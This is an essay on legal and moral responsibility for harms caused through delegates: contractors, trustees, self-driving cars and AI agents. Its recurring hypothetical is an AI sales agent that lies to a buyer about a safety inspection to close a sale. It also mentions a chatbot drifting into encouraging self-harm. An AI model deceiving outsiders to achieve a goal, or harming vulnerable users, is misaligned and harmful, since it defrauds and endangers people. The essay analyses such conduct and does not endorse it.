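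Barclays arranged the appointments, told the doctor what to assess and gave him a form with the bank's name at the top. Two courts held the bank liable. The Court of Appeal thought that recent cases, including *Cox v Ministry of Justice*, had displaced the contractor rule. *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor* (Redmond and Cross, 2020) explains that those cases depended on whether the wrongdoer's work was an integral part of the defendant's business, and whether the defendant had created the risk by giving him the work.

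The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that the question was still whether the wrongdoer was in business on his own account or in a relationship akin to employment. Dr Bates had a portfolio of other patients and clients. Barclays paid him a fee for each report and no retainer, and he could refuse any examination. Barclays chose the questions, but companies also tell independent contractors such as auditors and window cleaners what they want. Once a court finds that the wrongdoer ran an independent business, it does not go on to ask who created the risk.

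Redmond and Cross welcome the decision, partly because it lets businesses and their insurers know in advance who will pay for what. They argue that Barclays did not create the risks of a medical practice by becoming one of its clients, any more than a travelling sales executive becomes part of the taxi trade by taking a cab. They accept that the bank exposed its job applicants to the risk, but consider the doctor's relationship with those applicants irrelevant in principle. They seem to dismiss that relationship too quickly. The executive chooses the cab and rides in it, whereas Barclays chose the doctor and the applicants had to undress for him if they wanted the job.

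The claimants sued the bank because the doctor's estate had already gone to his heirs. The court assumed that he had carried liability insurance, though Redmond and Cross think it quite possible that the policy did not cover deliberate abuse. Under the rule, the doctor was the person responsible, even though he was dead and his estate had no money left to pay a claim. One of several ways around the rule is to argue that the bank itself owed the claimants a duty that it could not delegate to a doctor, but they did not argue this.

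### When hiring a contractor is not enough

Sections 410 to 429 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* contain the exceptions to the rule. Haynes Boone's *Construction Law Practice Tip* quotes a Minnesota court's 1937 remark that the rule was by then important mainly as a "preamble" to its exceptions.

A principal who carelessly chooses a contractor can be liable for that choice under section 411. Some states have been slow to accept such claims. In *Alonzo v. Menholt*, a Minnesota Supreme Court case about a road crash, a farm argued that the state did not recognise a claim for careless selection of a contractor. The trial court allowed the claim, although the Minnesota Supreme Court had never expressly adopted it. The exception assumes that the principal had something to check, such as references, a licence or a record of earlier jobs, and that checking would have shown whether the contractor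 was good or bad.

The duty may continue after the hiring. Posner assumed that a principal who learns that a contractor is careless, and neither corrects nor dismisses him, must compensate outsiders whom the contractor later injures. In the case before him, an oil company's supervisors had often seen a contractor's sandblaster climb out of the company's storage tanks with dust on his face, and they knew that his hood didn't keep the dust out. The sandblaster died of silicosis, a lung disease, as had the two men who did the job before him. The company still won, largely because injured workers have a separate compensation scheme. A buyer of heaters has no such scheme, so an owner who caught the broker lying to customers in March and kept using him could well be liable for what the broker said in June.

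Careless instructions are another exception. Under Section 410, a principal is liable for what a contractor does under the principal's negligent orders as if the principal had done it. If the owner tells the broker to say that the heaters have passed an inspection, the broker's independence does not protect the owner. Section 414 covers principals who keep control over part of the work and use it carelessly. Esposito explains in *A Court's Silence Broken* that in Illinois this control has to extend to the operative details, and general control over safety is not enough.

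These two exceptions assume that the harmful choice was the principal's. They don't fit an open instruction well, because leaving out a limit is different from ordering someone to go past it. The owner's best argument is that any competent broker knows not to invent an inspection. That argument fails if the owner had reason to think this broker would take "best price you can get" as permission to invent one.

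When work is dangerous even if everyone does it properly, the principal is liable along with the contractor. Posner gives two reasons. First, the safest course may be to do less of the work or something else, and only the principal can decide that. A power company choosing between road and rail for its nuclear waste will compare their safety more carefully if it has to pay for accidents. Second, the contractor may be unable to pay for the harm. If principals were never liable, they could save money by giving dangerous jobs to "judgment-proof" contractors, who have too few assets to be worth suing and so have little reason to be careful.

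Courts apply this exception narrowly. In *Van Fossen*, a man who worked for contractors at an Iowa power plant wore his dusty clothes home for years. His wife, who washed them, died of a cancer that asbestos commonly causes. The court held that the plant's owners were not liable, because the danger came from the contractors' failure to take routine precautions, such as washing the clothes at work, and was not inherent in the construction and maintenance. The heater seller's lie also falls outside the exception, because selling heaters is safe when the seller tells the truth.

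### Duties that stay with the principal

In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Basildon, Essex. A contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, so the council responsible for the school was not vicariously liable for their negligence. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court still allowed her claim against the council to go ahead. Lord Sumption explained that the council had its own duty to ensure that whoever taught the children took care. Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty. Despite the name, the school can delegate the work, and usually does, but it stays responsible for how the contractor does it.

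Leaving aside older cases about hazards and highways, Sumption found five features in the cases where courts had imposed such a duty:

- the claimant is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection;
- an existing relationship places the claimant in the defendant's care and implies a duty to protect them, not just a duty to avoid harming them;
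- the claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work personally or through others;
- the defendant has handed the contractor part of that same duty, and with it the care of the claimant;
- the contractor was negligent in doing that part, and not in some side matter.

Control over the means is irrelevant here. Sumption wrote that the defendant is liable "in spite of the fact that he may have none". Liability depends instead on control over the claimant, who has to go where the school sends her. He also wanted to keep the exception from replacing the general rule. For example, a council that only has to arrange a child's transport to school is not liable for the taxi firm's negligence.

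Later courts have built on this. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), England's Court of Appeal held the owner of a dental practice liable for the negligence of self-employed dentists who treated his patients. 1 Crown Office Row's *Hughes v Rattan [2022] EWCA Civ 107* (2022) notes that he was not vicariously liable for the dentists, so his liability rested on the non-delegable duty. Australia's High Court went further in February 2026, in a case about a priest who sexually abused a 13-year-old boy in 1969. According to Clyde & Co's *A New Frontier for Institutional Liability* (2026), the court overturned its own precedent and held that a delegate's intentional crime can breach the principal's non-delegable duty.

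None of this helps the buyer of the heaters, because the buyer was never in the shop's care. A care home that let an AI agent manage its residents' medicines would be much closer to the facts of *Woodland*.

### A trustee, a prescribing doctor and a helicopter

Some rules outside the law of contractors also depend on who exercised judgment. Trustees, who manage money for other people's benefit, traditionally could not delegate investment decisions. Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), a model law that most US states have adopted, allows it if the trustee takes reasonable care in selecting the investment manager, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the manager's actions. A trustee who does so is not liable for the manager's decisions. The beneficiaries instead have a claim against the manager, who owes the trust a duty of reasonable care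 to comply with the terms and, by accepting the job, submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts.

The trustee rule requires more of the principal than the ordinary contractor rule does. To meet its conditions, a shop owner would have to check the broker's record, tell him what he could promise buyers, and read some of his messages. Only telling him "best price you can get" would not be enough.

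Drug makers have a similar release in most US states under the learned intermediary doctrine. Manufacturers ordinarily have to warn the people who use a dangerous product. The maker of a prescription drug can instead warn the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether the benefit is worth the risk. If the warning was adequate and the doctor carelessly ignored it, the patient's claim is against the doctor. If the maker left out a serious risk, it can't rely on the doctor's judgment, because it didn't give the doctor the information needed to make that decision. Some courts also refuse the defence for mass vaccination, where no doctor considers each patient individually.

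In *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court applied the same principle in reverse and released a delegate who had been told what to do. David Boyle, the co-pilot of a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

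Justice Scalia contrasted this with an official who orders helicopters from stock by model number, where the hatches happen to open outwards. The government has made no decision about the hatches, so the manufacturer has no defence. The more an instruction leaves open, the more responsibility stays with the person who fills in the details. A broker who in good faith read out the owner's false script would have an argument similar to that defence, but a broker who made up the inspector would not.

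### Why an AI agent does not fit the rule

These rules release someone from responsibility on the assumption that another party is competent to make the decision and can be held responsible for it. The broker, the investment manager and the prescribing doctor can each understand the job, refuse it, and pay damages or lose a licence if they do it badly. The assumption fits less well in *Boyle*, because the US government is largely immune from damages claims over military design. It answers to Congress and the voters instead, but that does not compensate a dead pilot's family. The assumption also fits less well in *Barclays*, since the doctor could have been held liable only while he was alive or his estate still had money.

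Several of the exceptions apply where the assumption fails. A principal may carelessly hire a contractor who is not competent to make the decisions, or give dangerous work to a firm that has no money to pay damages.

An AI agent can't be held liable for how it sells heaters, however good it is at selling them. It owns nothing, carries no insurance, and can't defend a lawsuit or lose a licence. The *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* defines an independent contractor as "a person who contracts with another", but an AI agent is not a legal person and makes no contract with the owner. A trustee could choose an AI agent carefully, limit what it may buy and review its trades every week, but the beneficiaries would get no claim against the agent to replace the one they gave up against the trustee.

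The control test doesn't clearly classify an AI agent either. The owner can interrupt the agent and rewrite its instructions at any time, as an employer could, but can't direct how the model produces a sentence. The questions about how the delegate is paid and what relationship both parties believe they are creating don't make sense for software.

If a court treated the AI agent as a contractor, the owner would not be liable and the buyer would have a claim only against a program. Posner worried about principals who hire contractors with too few assets to pay damages, and an AI agent has none. The rule would therefore encourage a shop that wanted to profit from lies to use software to tell them, because the shop would not have to pay damages.

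A court could avoid this by refusing to apply the contractor rule to software. The owner might then be liable, as on the view that an AI agent is a tool, but the court would need a different reason for holding the owner liable. The contractor rule releases principals who lacked control because someone else had control and is responsible for how they used it. The owner of an AI agent may have just as little control, but the agent can't bear responsibility in the owner's place. The rule by itself does not show whether responsibility should then return to the owner, pass to the developer who shaped the means, or fall on nobody.

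## Why control over the means may point to the developer of an AI agent

An AI agent can't pay for the lie about the heaters, but the company that trained it probably can. A developer has assets, can buy insurance and can defend a lawsuit. It also had more influence than the shop's owner over how the agent handles a hesitant buyer. The argument for holding the developer responsible runs like this:

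1. The owner set the goal and left the means open.
2. The AI agent picked the means, including the invented inspector.
3. The developer shaped how the agent picks means.
4. Whoever controls the means answers for the harm they do.
5. So the developer answers for the lie.

Step 1 is only partly true, because the developer did not make all the relevant choices. The owner connected the agent to an email account and perhaps let it send messages the owner had not read. If a marketplace deployed the agent, the marketplace may have added its own instructions.

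In step 2, "picked" doesn't have to imply a free choice, or even a mind. It is enough that the sentence about the inspector came from the agent's handling of the task and that nobody had asked for it. The move from step 3 to step 4 is a larger difficulty, because it replaces "shaped" with "controls".

### Shaping a tendency and controlling an act

In the contractor cases, control means a right to direct the work while it is being done. The developer had no such right over the sale, and had never heard of the owner, the buyer or the heaters. By this test, the developer had no more control over the lie than a business college has over what its graduates tell customers.

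But the developer's influence continues while the agent works, so the comparison with a college understates it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it overnight, look for patterns of misuse and switch it off. In these respects it is more like a brake manufacturer, which is liable for badly designed brakes even though it is nowhere near the crash and doesn't know the driver.

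However, brake engineers can usually specify what their product will do, whereas training a language model changes how likely it is to give certain kinds of answer. Suppose a model lies to one hesitant buyer in 5,000, and more testing and training would reduce that to one in 50,000. The developer can choose between those two rates, but it can't choose which buyer hears the lie, and it may be unable to reach zero.

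An employer who pays salesmen only by commission is in a similar position. It knows the scheme will lead some of them to lie, but not which ones. How much it is to blame depends on what it knew about the lies and what a better scheme would have cost. Applied to a developer, the same test supports a narrower conclusion than step 5. The developer is responsible for choosing a design that produces too many lies, not for every lie. If it had cut the rate of lying as far as anyone could, the buyer would still have lost $10,000, but control would be a poor reason to make the developer pay.

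### Sorting harms by the interaction log

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) develops the argument into a framework for US courts. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentional action through plans. People commit to a goal, fill in the steps later and, when they act together, adjust their plans to each other's. Yao doesn't think AI agents share plans with people in this full sense. But users often behave as if they do, and check less as a result, so Yao uses the conditions for shared planning to find where a task went wrong.

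Yao distinguishes tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift, and divides joint planning according to who is following whom.

| Category | Example | Doctrine Yao applies | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: a person directs each step | The owner corrects an advert with a spelling checker | Ordinary law on product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning: the AI agent follows a person's instructions | The owner tells the agent to sell the heaters | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, for means the user neither controlled nor approved |
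| Joint planning: a person follows the AI system's advice | In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the interface hid its uncertainty, the professional if he ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift: the AI system takes up an aim nobody gave it | A companion chatbot gradually begins encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

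A single incident can pass through several categories, so courts would classify the particular step that did the harm. Yao proposes four questions that a court could answer from the interaction log, the timestamped record of prompts, messages, tool calls and approvals:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
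- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
- Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance because it was irreversible, affected outsiders or had legal consequences?

In the stock sale, the log would contain the owner's goal, a chain leading from that goal through "reassure the buyer" to the false message, and permission to email buyers. The lie is a bad means to the owner's end, which makes this joint planning. If the agent had kept the $20,000 and started its own heater business, there would be no such chain, and the case would be drift.

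The question about high-risk boundaries determines whether the agent should have stopped to ask, but it doesn't settle the category. A false safety claim to someone about to pay $20,000 seems serious enough that the agent should have asked. Yao would then consider whether the developer or deployer should have prevented the agent from sending the claim unreviewed. The owner might share the fault for knowingly letting the agent say anything.

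This is easier to apply after the event than to build into a product. Nearly every message to a buyer affects an outsider and could have legal consequences. If the agent asked the owner about all of them, the owner would be doing the job again. To ask only about the false messages, the agent would have to recognise them as false, and then it could just not send them.

Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard sets out what a careful developer would build. The agent must describe any high-risk act and get the user's confirmation before taking it. When the agent gives advice, the interface must show how certain the system is and where the information came from. During long tasks, the agent must check that it is still pursuing what the user asked for. The developer or deployer must keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. A court can establish whether a product had these features without judging the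 model's outputs, which most judges and juries lack the expertise to do.

A user who knowingly switches the agent to an autonomous mode takes on more of the fault, but Yao does not accept that this setting authorizes everything the agent does. For example, an instruction to "send replies autonomously" does not authorize the agent to invent damaging claims about someone.

The framework depends heavily on the log, and the company that keeps the log is often the one the victim wants to sue. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence against that company. Yao also accepts that nobody has tested the framework against actual judgments, and that users may habitually click through confirmations.

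### Who stands in for the contractor

For Yao, a user who gives only a goal is like a principal who hires an independent contractor, and so is generally not liable for the means used. The developer then resembles someone who "equipped the contractor with dangerous tools" and set no limits on their use.

But in contractor law, the contractor is liable. If a roofer carelessly drops a hammer on a passer-by, the passer-by sues the roofer. The shop that sold the hammer is liable only if, for example, the hammer was defective or the shop had reason to know that this roofer was dangerous. An AI agent takes the roofer's place in the analogy, but it is software and can't be sued. That is a reason to look for another defendant, but the analogy doesn't show who that should be.

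Yao therefore needs a further premise. One could be that the developer is itself the contractor, because the agent's choices are the developer's own work. This is hard to accept when the developer doesn't know that the job exists. A more plausible premise is that supplying an agent without adequate limits is wrong, and the "Reasonable Agent" standard is a good attempt to define that wrong. But then the developer is liable because of the bad design, and the comparison with contractors explains only why the user isn't liable.

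Yao's treatment of drift needs a similar addition. When an employee goes on a frolic, the employer is released and the employee pays. Yao likewise releases the user when the agent drifts, then relies on product liability, a separate body of law with its own conditions, to hold the developer liable. If the victim can't meet those conditions, nobody pays.

### When a car drives itself

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* avoids part of this problem by requiring a company to be responsible for a vehicle before its driver is released from responsibility. The government must first authorise the vehicle, which must be designed to travel with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to step in, and must be able to do so safely and legally in specified places and conditions. Each authorised vehicle also needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually expected to be its manufacturer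 or software developer, with general responsibility for keeping it up to that standard. The rules must aim to ensure that this company is reputable, competent and financially sound.

While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge", who could take control but is not doing so. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. If the car runs a red light by itself, neither its user nor the company is criminally liable for running the light. The government can instead order the company to fix the problem or compensate road users, or can impose a financial penalty. The Act keeps criminal penalties for other conduct, such as withholding safety information.

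The car may also signal the user to take over, which the Act calls a "transition demand". The user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely until the time is up, then give another signal and deal safely with a user who still hasn't responded. Once the time is up, the user loses the immunity, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed handover.

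The user keeps a good deal of responsibility even while the car is driving. The immunity doesn't extend to the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user can still commit an offence. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the user chooses not to move. Users lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make the feature work outside the authorised places or conditions. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, which summarises the proposals that led to the Act, adds insurance, checking loads and children's seat belts to the user's responsibilities.

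A different statute, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, deals with compensation. The insurer pays people whom a self-driving car injures or whose property it damages, and can then recover the money from anyone else liable for the accident, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software, the sensors or the owner was at fault before being paid.

The 2024 immunity has not yet protected anyone. The government can't authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement first. Lightwood, the minister responsible, said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the statement would go to Parliament in 2027. The law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second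 half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Some of the Act is already in force, including most of the part on permits for automated passenger services, which took effect on 15 May 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. But the government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), leaves the details of authorisation to a later consultation and the safety of handovers to other rules.

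### From cars to AI agents

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, would extend this approach to AI agents. It proposes five levels of autonomy, based on how wide the agent's functions are, what outside systems it can reach, and whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts. Liability stays largely with the user at the lower levels, and more of it moves to the developers at the higher levels. The brief counts everyone who builds the model or the software around it as a developer. It is inconsistent about level 3. In the summary, responsibility begins to move to developers at that level, but the main text groups it with the levels at which the user is in charge.

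The 2024 Act sets a single threshold, and a public authority decides which vehicles meet it, so the British scheme is also less of a sliding scale than the brief makes it sound. Nobody makes that decision for AI agents. Interface acknowledges this difference and concludes that users must take more care in choosing an agent, since no regulator has assured them that it is safe to leave unsupervised. It also worries that people would deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if less control always meant less liability. The shop's owner, for example, could then reduce the risk of being sued by choosing the agent that asked the fewest questions.

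Interface hopes that its scheme would encourage developers to build in more points at which users can intervene. But if each click moved liability back to the user, developers might also add approval buttons that users click without reading. To prevent this, a test drawing on the British handover rules could count a request for approval only if the user could see what was at stake and had time to check it, and if the agent waited in the meantime. A button marked "Confirm sale at $20,000" would not meet that standard if the message about the inspector was hidden three screens away.

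### Liability for a badly designed product

Courts in product liability cases already consider whether a developer chose a bad design. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on the subject, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The heater buyer might propose, as the alternative, a check that compares every factual claim about the goods with the owner's records, but would have to show that it was feasible and would not have made the agent much worse at its job. Lawyers often call this strict liability, but in design cases the test is close to asking whether the designer was careless.

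US courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. Most US courts also don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses like the heater buyer's.

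The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) counts software as a product, including software as a service and AI systems, as Pliauskaite (2024) explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*. The legal research service DataGuidance reports that one of the directive's recitals treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary.

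A claimant under the directive must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider whether it can keep learning after its release. If a company disobeys a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical difficulties make the case excessively hard to prove, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

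The directive also treats a product as within its manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply software updates, and the manufacturer can't escape liability just because a software defect appeared after the sale. So having the power to change a model gives a developer control, even if the developer took no part in the conversation with the buyer.

Even so, the directive would not help the buyer of the heaters. It covers individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) states that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. If the lie led a family to run a faulty heater and they were burned, they could at least try to claim against the agent's developer, though a claim against the heater's maker would be easier.

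A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. Lawmakers in the European Parliament remain divided over reviving AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member remarked, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits less well when an AI agent loses its user's savings, and the new product rules help least with financial losses.

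### Software that turns down job applicants

*Mobley v. Workday*, a US hiring case, involves a different basis for holding the developer responsible. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday argued that it was not the employer and only supplied tools that its customers used.

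In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for Northern California, allowed the case to continue. Anti-discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents. She held that Workday could be one because employers had allegedly given it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that is "participating in the decision-making process". For example, if an employer asks for drivers and a program removes everyone without a driving licence, the program is only applying the employer's rule. Workday's software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others by its own assessment.

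The ruling supports the idea that a company becomes more responsible as its software decides more. It is a weaker precedent for holding developers responsible in general, because Workday was supplying a continuing service to employers, so the judge could treat the company itself as the delegate. A developer that only trained a model may have no relationship with the person using it. The ruling also does not release the employers, since an agent can be liable under these statutes alongside them.

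In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

### What deployers and users change

Developers can fairly object that much of an agent's behaviour depends on the deployer, who chooses its tools, writes its hidden instructions and decides which actions need approval. A model that is harmless when it answers questions about opening hours might be reckless when it can sign contracts.

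But developers also decide which settings a deployer may change. Suppose the marketplace told the agent to close every sale, and the agent lied to do so. Both companies would have contributed, the marketplace by giving that instruction and the developer by building a model that responded to it by lying. If the marketplace had also switched off a fact-checking step that the developer recommended, the marketplace would bear most of the responsibility. The two companies can agree in their contract who ultimately pays, although Interface warns that deployers often bear an unfair share because they have less bargaining power.

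The objection is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer can't update or switch off someone else's copy, so it lacks the continuing control that makes the case against the developer of a hosted service persuasive. If a firm downloads such a model and trains it further on transcripts of high-pressure salesmen, and the model then starts lying to buyers, the firm is the obvious party to blame.

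Existing rules treat altered products this way. Under the UK's 2018 Act, an insurer that has paid an accident victim can recover money from a policyholder whose prohibited changes to the car's software caused the accident, to the extent the policy provides. Under the EU directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

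Altering a model doesn't always excuse its original developer, however. If the model lied just as readily before the firm retrained it, the fault was there from the start. This may be easier to prove for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the original remains available and an expert can put the same questions to both versions. The developer also chose to publish the model, and if it knew that others could easily remove the safeguards, it can't claim to be surprised that someone did.

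The developer's best defence is that the owner deliberately misused the agent. An owner who writes "tell buyers the heaters passed an inspection" has chosen the means, so the argument for holding the developer responsible, which assumed an open instruction, no longer applies. The developer might still be at fault for supplying a tool that made a foreseeable fraud much easier. The case is harder when an owner writes "best price you can get, and I don't want to know how". This owner has not asked for a lie but seems willing to profit from one. A well-designed agent would not treat that instruction as permission to deceive, so if the owner's agent did, the buyer would have a complaint against the developer as well as the owner.

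## The view that a delegate's free choice makes the act the delegate's own

On this view, discretion shifts responsibility because an act the delegate freely chooses is the delegate's alone. Neither the owner nor the developer told the buyer that an inspector had passed the heaters. If the delegate was a salesman, he thought of the lie, decided to tell it and could have told the truth instead. The owner may have to compensate the buyer, but can still insist that the lie was the salesman's own act.

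This view has had little effect on the liability of employers, who pay for many wrongs that their employees freely chose. It has more force in morality and criminal law, where what a person did usually matters, not just who can best bear the cost.

### How far the description of an act can stretch

People can describe one act in several ways, depending on how many of its consequences they include. In "Action and Responsibility" (1965), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined that Peter opens a door by turning a key, and the opening door startles Paul. We can say that Peter turned the key, opened the door or startled Paul, and all three describe the same movement of his hand. Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because the description can stretch to take in the consequences or shrink to leave them out.

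Donald Davidson took up the idea in "Agency" (1971). In his example, a man moves his finger and thereby flips a switch, lights up a room and alerts a prowler. Davidson held that the man performs a single action with several descriptions, though he may not have intended to alert anyone. Davidson thought that only agents' acts can be redescribed in terms of their consequences in this way, and he treated this as a mark of agency.

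In both examples, nobody else makes a decision after the first movement, but in the stock sale the salesman does. "The owner sold the heaters" is true even if the owner was asleep when the salesman closed the deal, but "the owner lied to the buyer" is false, because people can sell things through others, whereas lying depends on what the speaker believes. This doesn't settle who is to blame, since an owner can be at fault for a lie someone else told.

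The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose view Steward (2014) discusses in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, offered a reason why responsibility for the effects of an act tends to stop at another person. In their simplest case of responsibility, someone pushes or breaks something and we just say "He did it". Someone who burns down a forest by dropping a cigarette has done something similar at longer range, because only ordinary conditions such as dry grass come between the cigarette and the fire. If the harm also requires a second person to act, it no longer looks like an extension of what the first person did. Steward doubts that breaking a window differs in kind from causing it to break, but a second person's decision may still be a different kind of link from dry grass.

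### Free, deliberate and informed

In *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised in 1985), Hart and Honoré turned this thought into a principle. An earlier actor normally stops being causally responsible for a harm if a second person brings it about by a free, deliberate and informed act. The second person must also intend to exploit the situation the first created, and must not be acting in concert with the first. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act".

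The House of Lords relied on the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the injection, because informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical study of the English criminal cases, describes it as strange to treat an addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice.

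Hart and Honoré did not count an act as free if the person acted under threat or in a panic, or because a legal or moral duty required it. A salesman who lies to earn a commission acts freely, but one who lies because his employer has threatened to sack him unless he sells the heaters by Friday may not.

They changed their minds about what makes an act deliberate, as Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*. In 1959 they required the second person to intend the consequence that followed. By 1985 they thought this was a mistake, and required only that the person treated the situation as an opportunity to do what he did. The difference would matter if the heaters burned down the buyer's warehouse. The salesman lied to get the buyer's money and did not intend a fire. Under the earlier version, his lie would not break the causal link between the owner and the fire, but under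 the later version it could.

An act is informed if the person knows the facts that matter. A salesman who reads out a certificate that the owner has secretly forged is not informed, so the owner remains responsible for the false statement. But it can be hard to say which facts matter. In *R v Field*, a man who knew he stood to inherit under an older friend's will secretly drugged the friend for months to make him doubt his sanity. One evening he encouraged the friend to drink a lot of whisky, which, combined with a sedative, killed him. The friend knew what he was drinking, but did not know that Field wanted him dead. In 2021 the Court of Appeal accepted that not knowing this could make his decision to drink uninformed, and upheld Field's conviction for murder. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends the result but not the reasoning, because Field's secret purpose did not change what the friend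 was drinking.

The heater salesman lied freely, deliberately and with full knowledge. The owner has more trouble with the requirement that the two not act in concert. Two burglars act in concert, so neither can escape responsibility by pointing to the other's free choices. The owner and the salesman also had a common plan, but it was to sell heaters, not to lie about them. An owner who would have been horrified by the lie can fairly say that the salesman went outside the plan, but this is harder to believe from an owner who said "I don't want to know how".

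### Reasons and opportunities

Hart and Honoré thought that people who get others to do things can still be responsible. They treated inducing, ordering and persuading as relations between people, distinct from ordinary causing. In their view, a cause and its effect have to fit some rough general pattern, as lighted cigarettes and forest fires do, and human decisions fit such patterns much less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) adds that we often can't tell whether someone would have acted differently without a particular piece of advice. We know only that the reasons the person considered were together enough.

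The entry lists many ways one person can influence another, including advising, encouraging, helping, permitting, coercing and deceiving. It is natural to say that someone who coerced or deceived another person caused that person's act, but less natural to say it of someone who only gave advice. Criminal law deals with many of the weaker relations through its rules on complicity. For example, someone who pays for a killing is an accomplice to it, even though the killer acted freely.

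A later version of the entry, also called *Causation in the Law* and written by the legal philosopher John Gardner, draws a distinction that helps with open instructions. People bear more of the risk of what they give others a reason to do than of what they merely give them an opportunity to do. The instruction "best price you can get" gives the salesman a reason to sell and, for the most part, only an opportunity to lie. If the owner adds a large bonus for every sale and makes it known that nobody checks, the salesman also has a strong reason to lie. The salesman has the same discretion in both cases, but the owner is more responsible for how he uses it in the second. The distinction isn't sharp, because a lie is one way of getting a good price, and any pressure to succeed is some reason to cheat.

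### What people pick out as the cause

Hart and Honoré claimed to be describing common sense, but their evidence was mostly their own sense of how people talk. Summers compares their claims with later psychology experiments and finds support for two of their principles. People tend to pick out abnormal events as causes, and they give special weight to voluntary human acts.

One experiment used an example from Hart and Honoré's book, in which someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and the flames are about to go out when something revives them. Participants rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than wind that did the same. There is less evidence on the three conditions. Experiments supported the requirement that the act be informed, but gave conflicting results on whether the second person has to intend the consequences. When Summers wrote, nobody had tested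 whether pressure on that person matters.

Psychologists also found that "abnormal" covers breaking a rule as well as doing something unusual. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Both groups usually take pens, but only the assistants are allowed to. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

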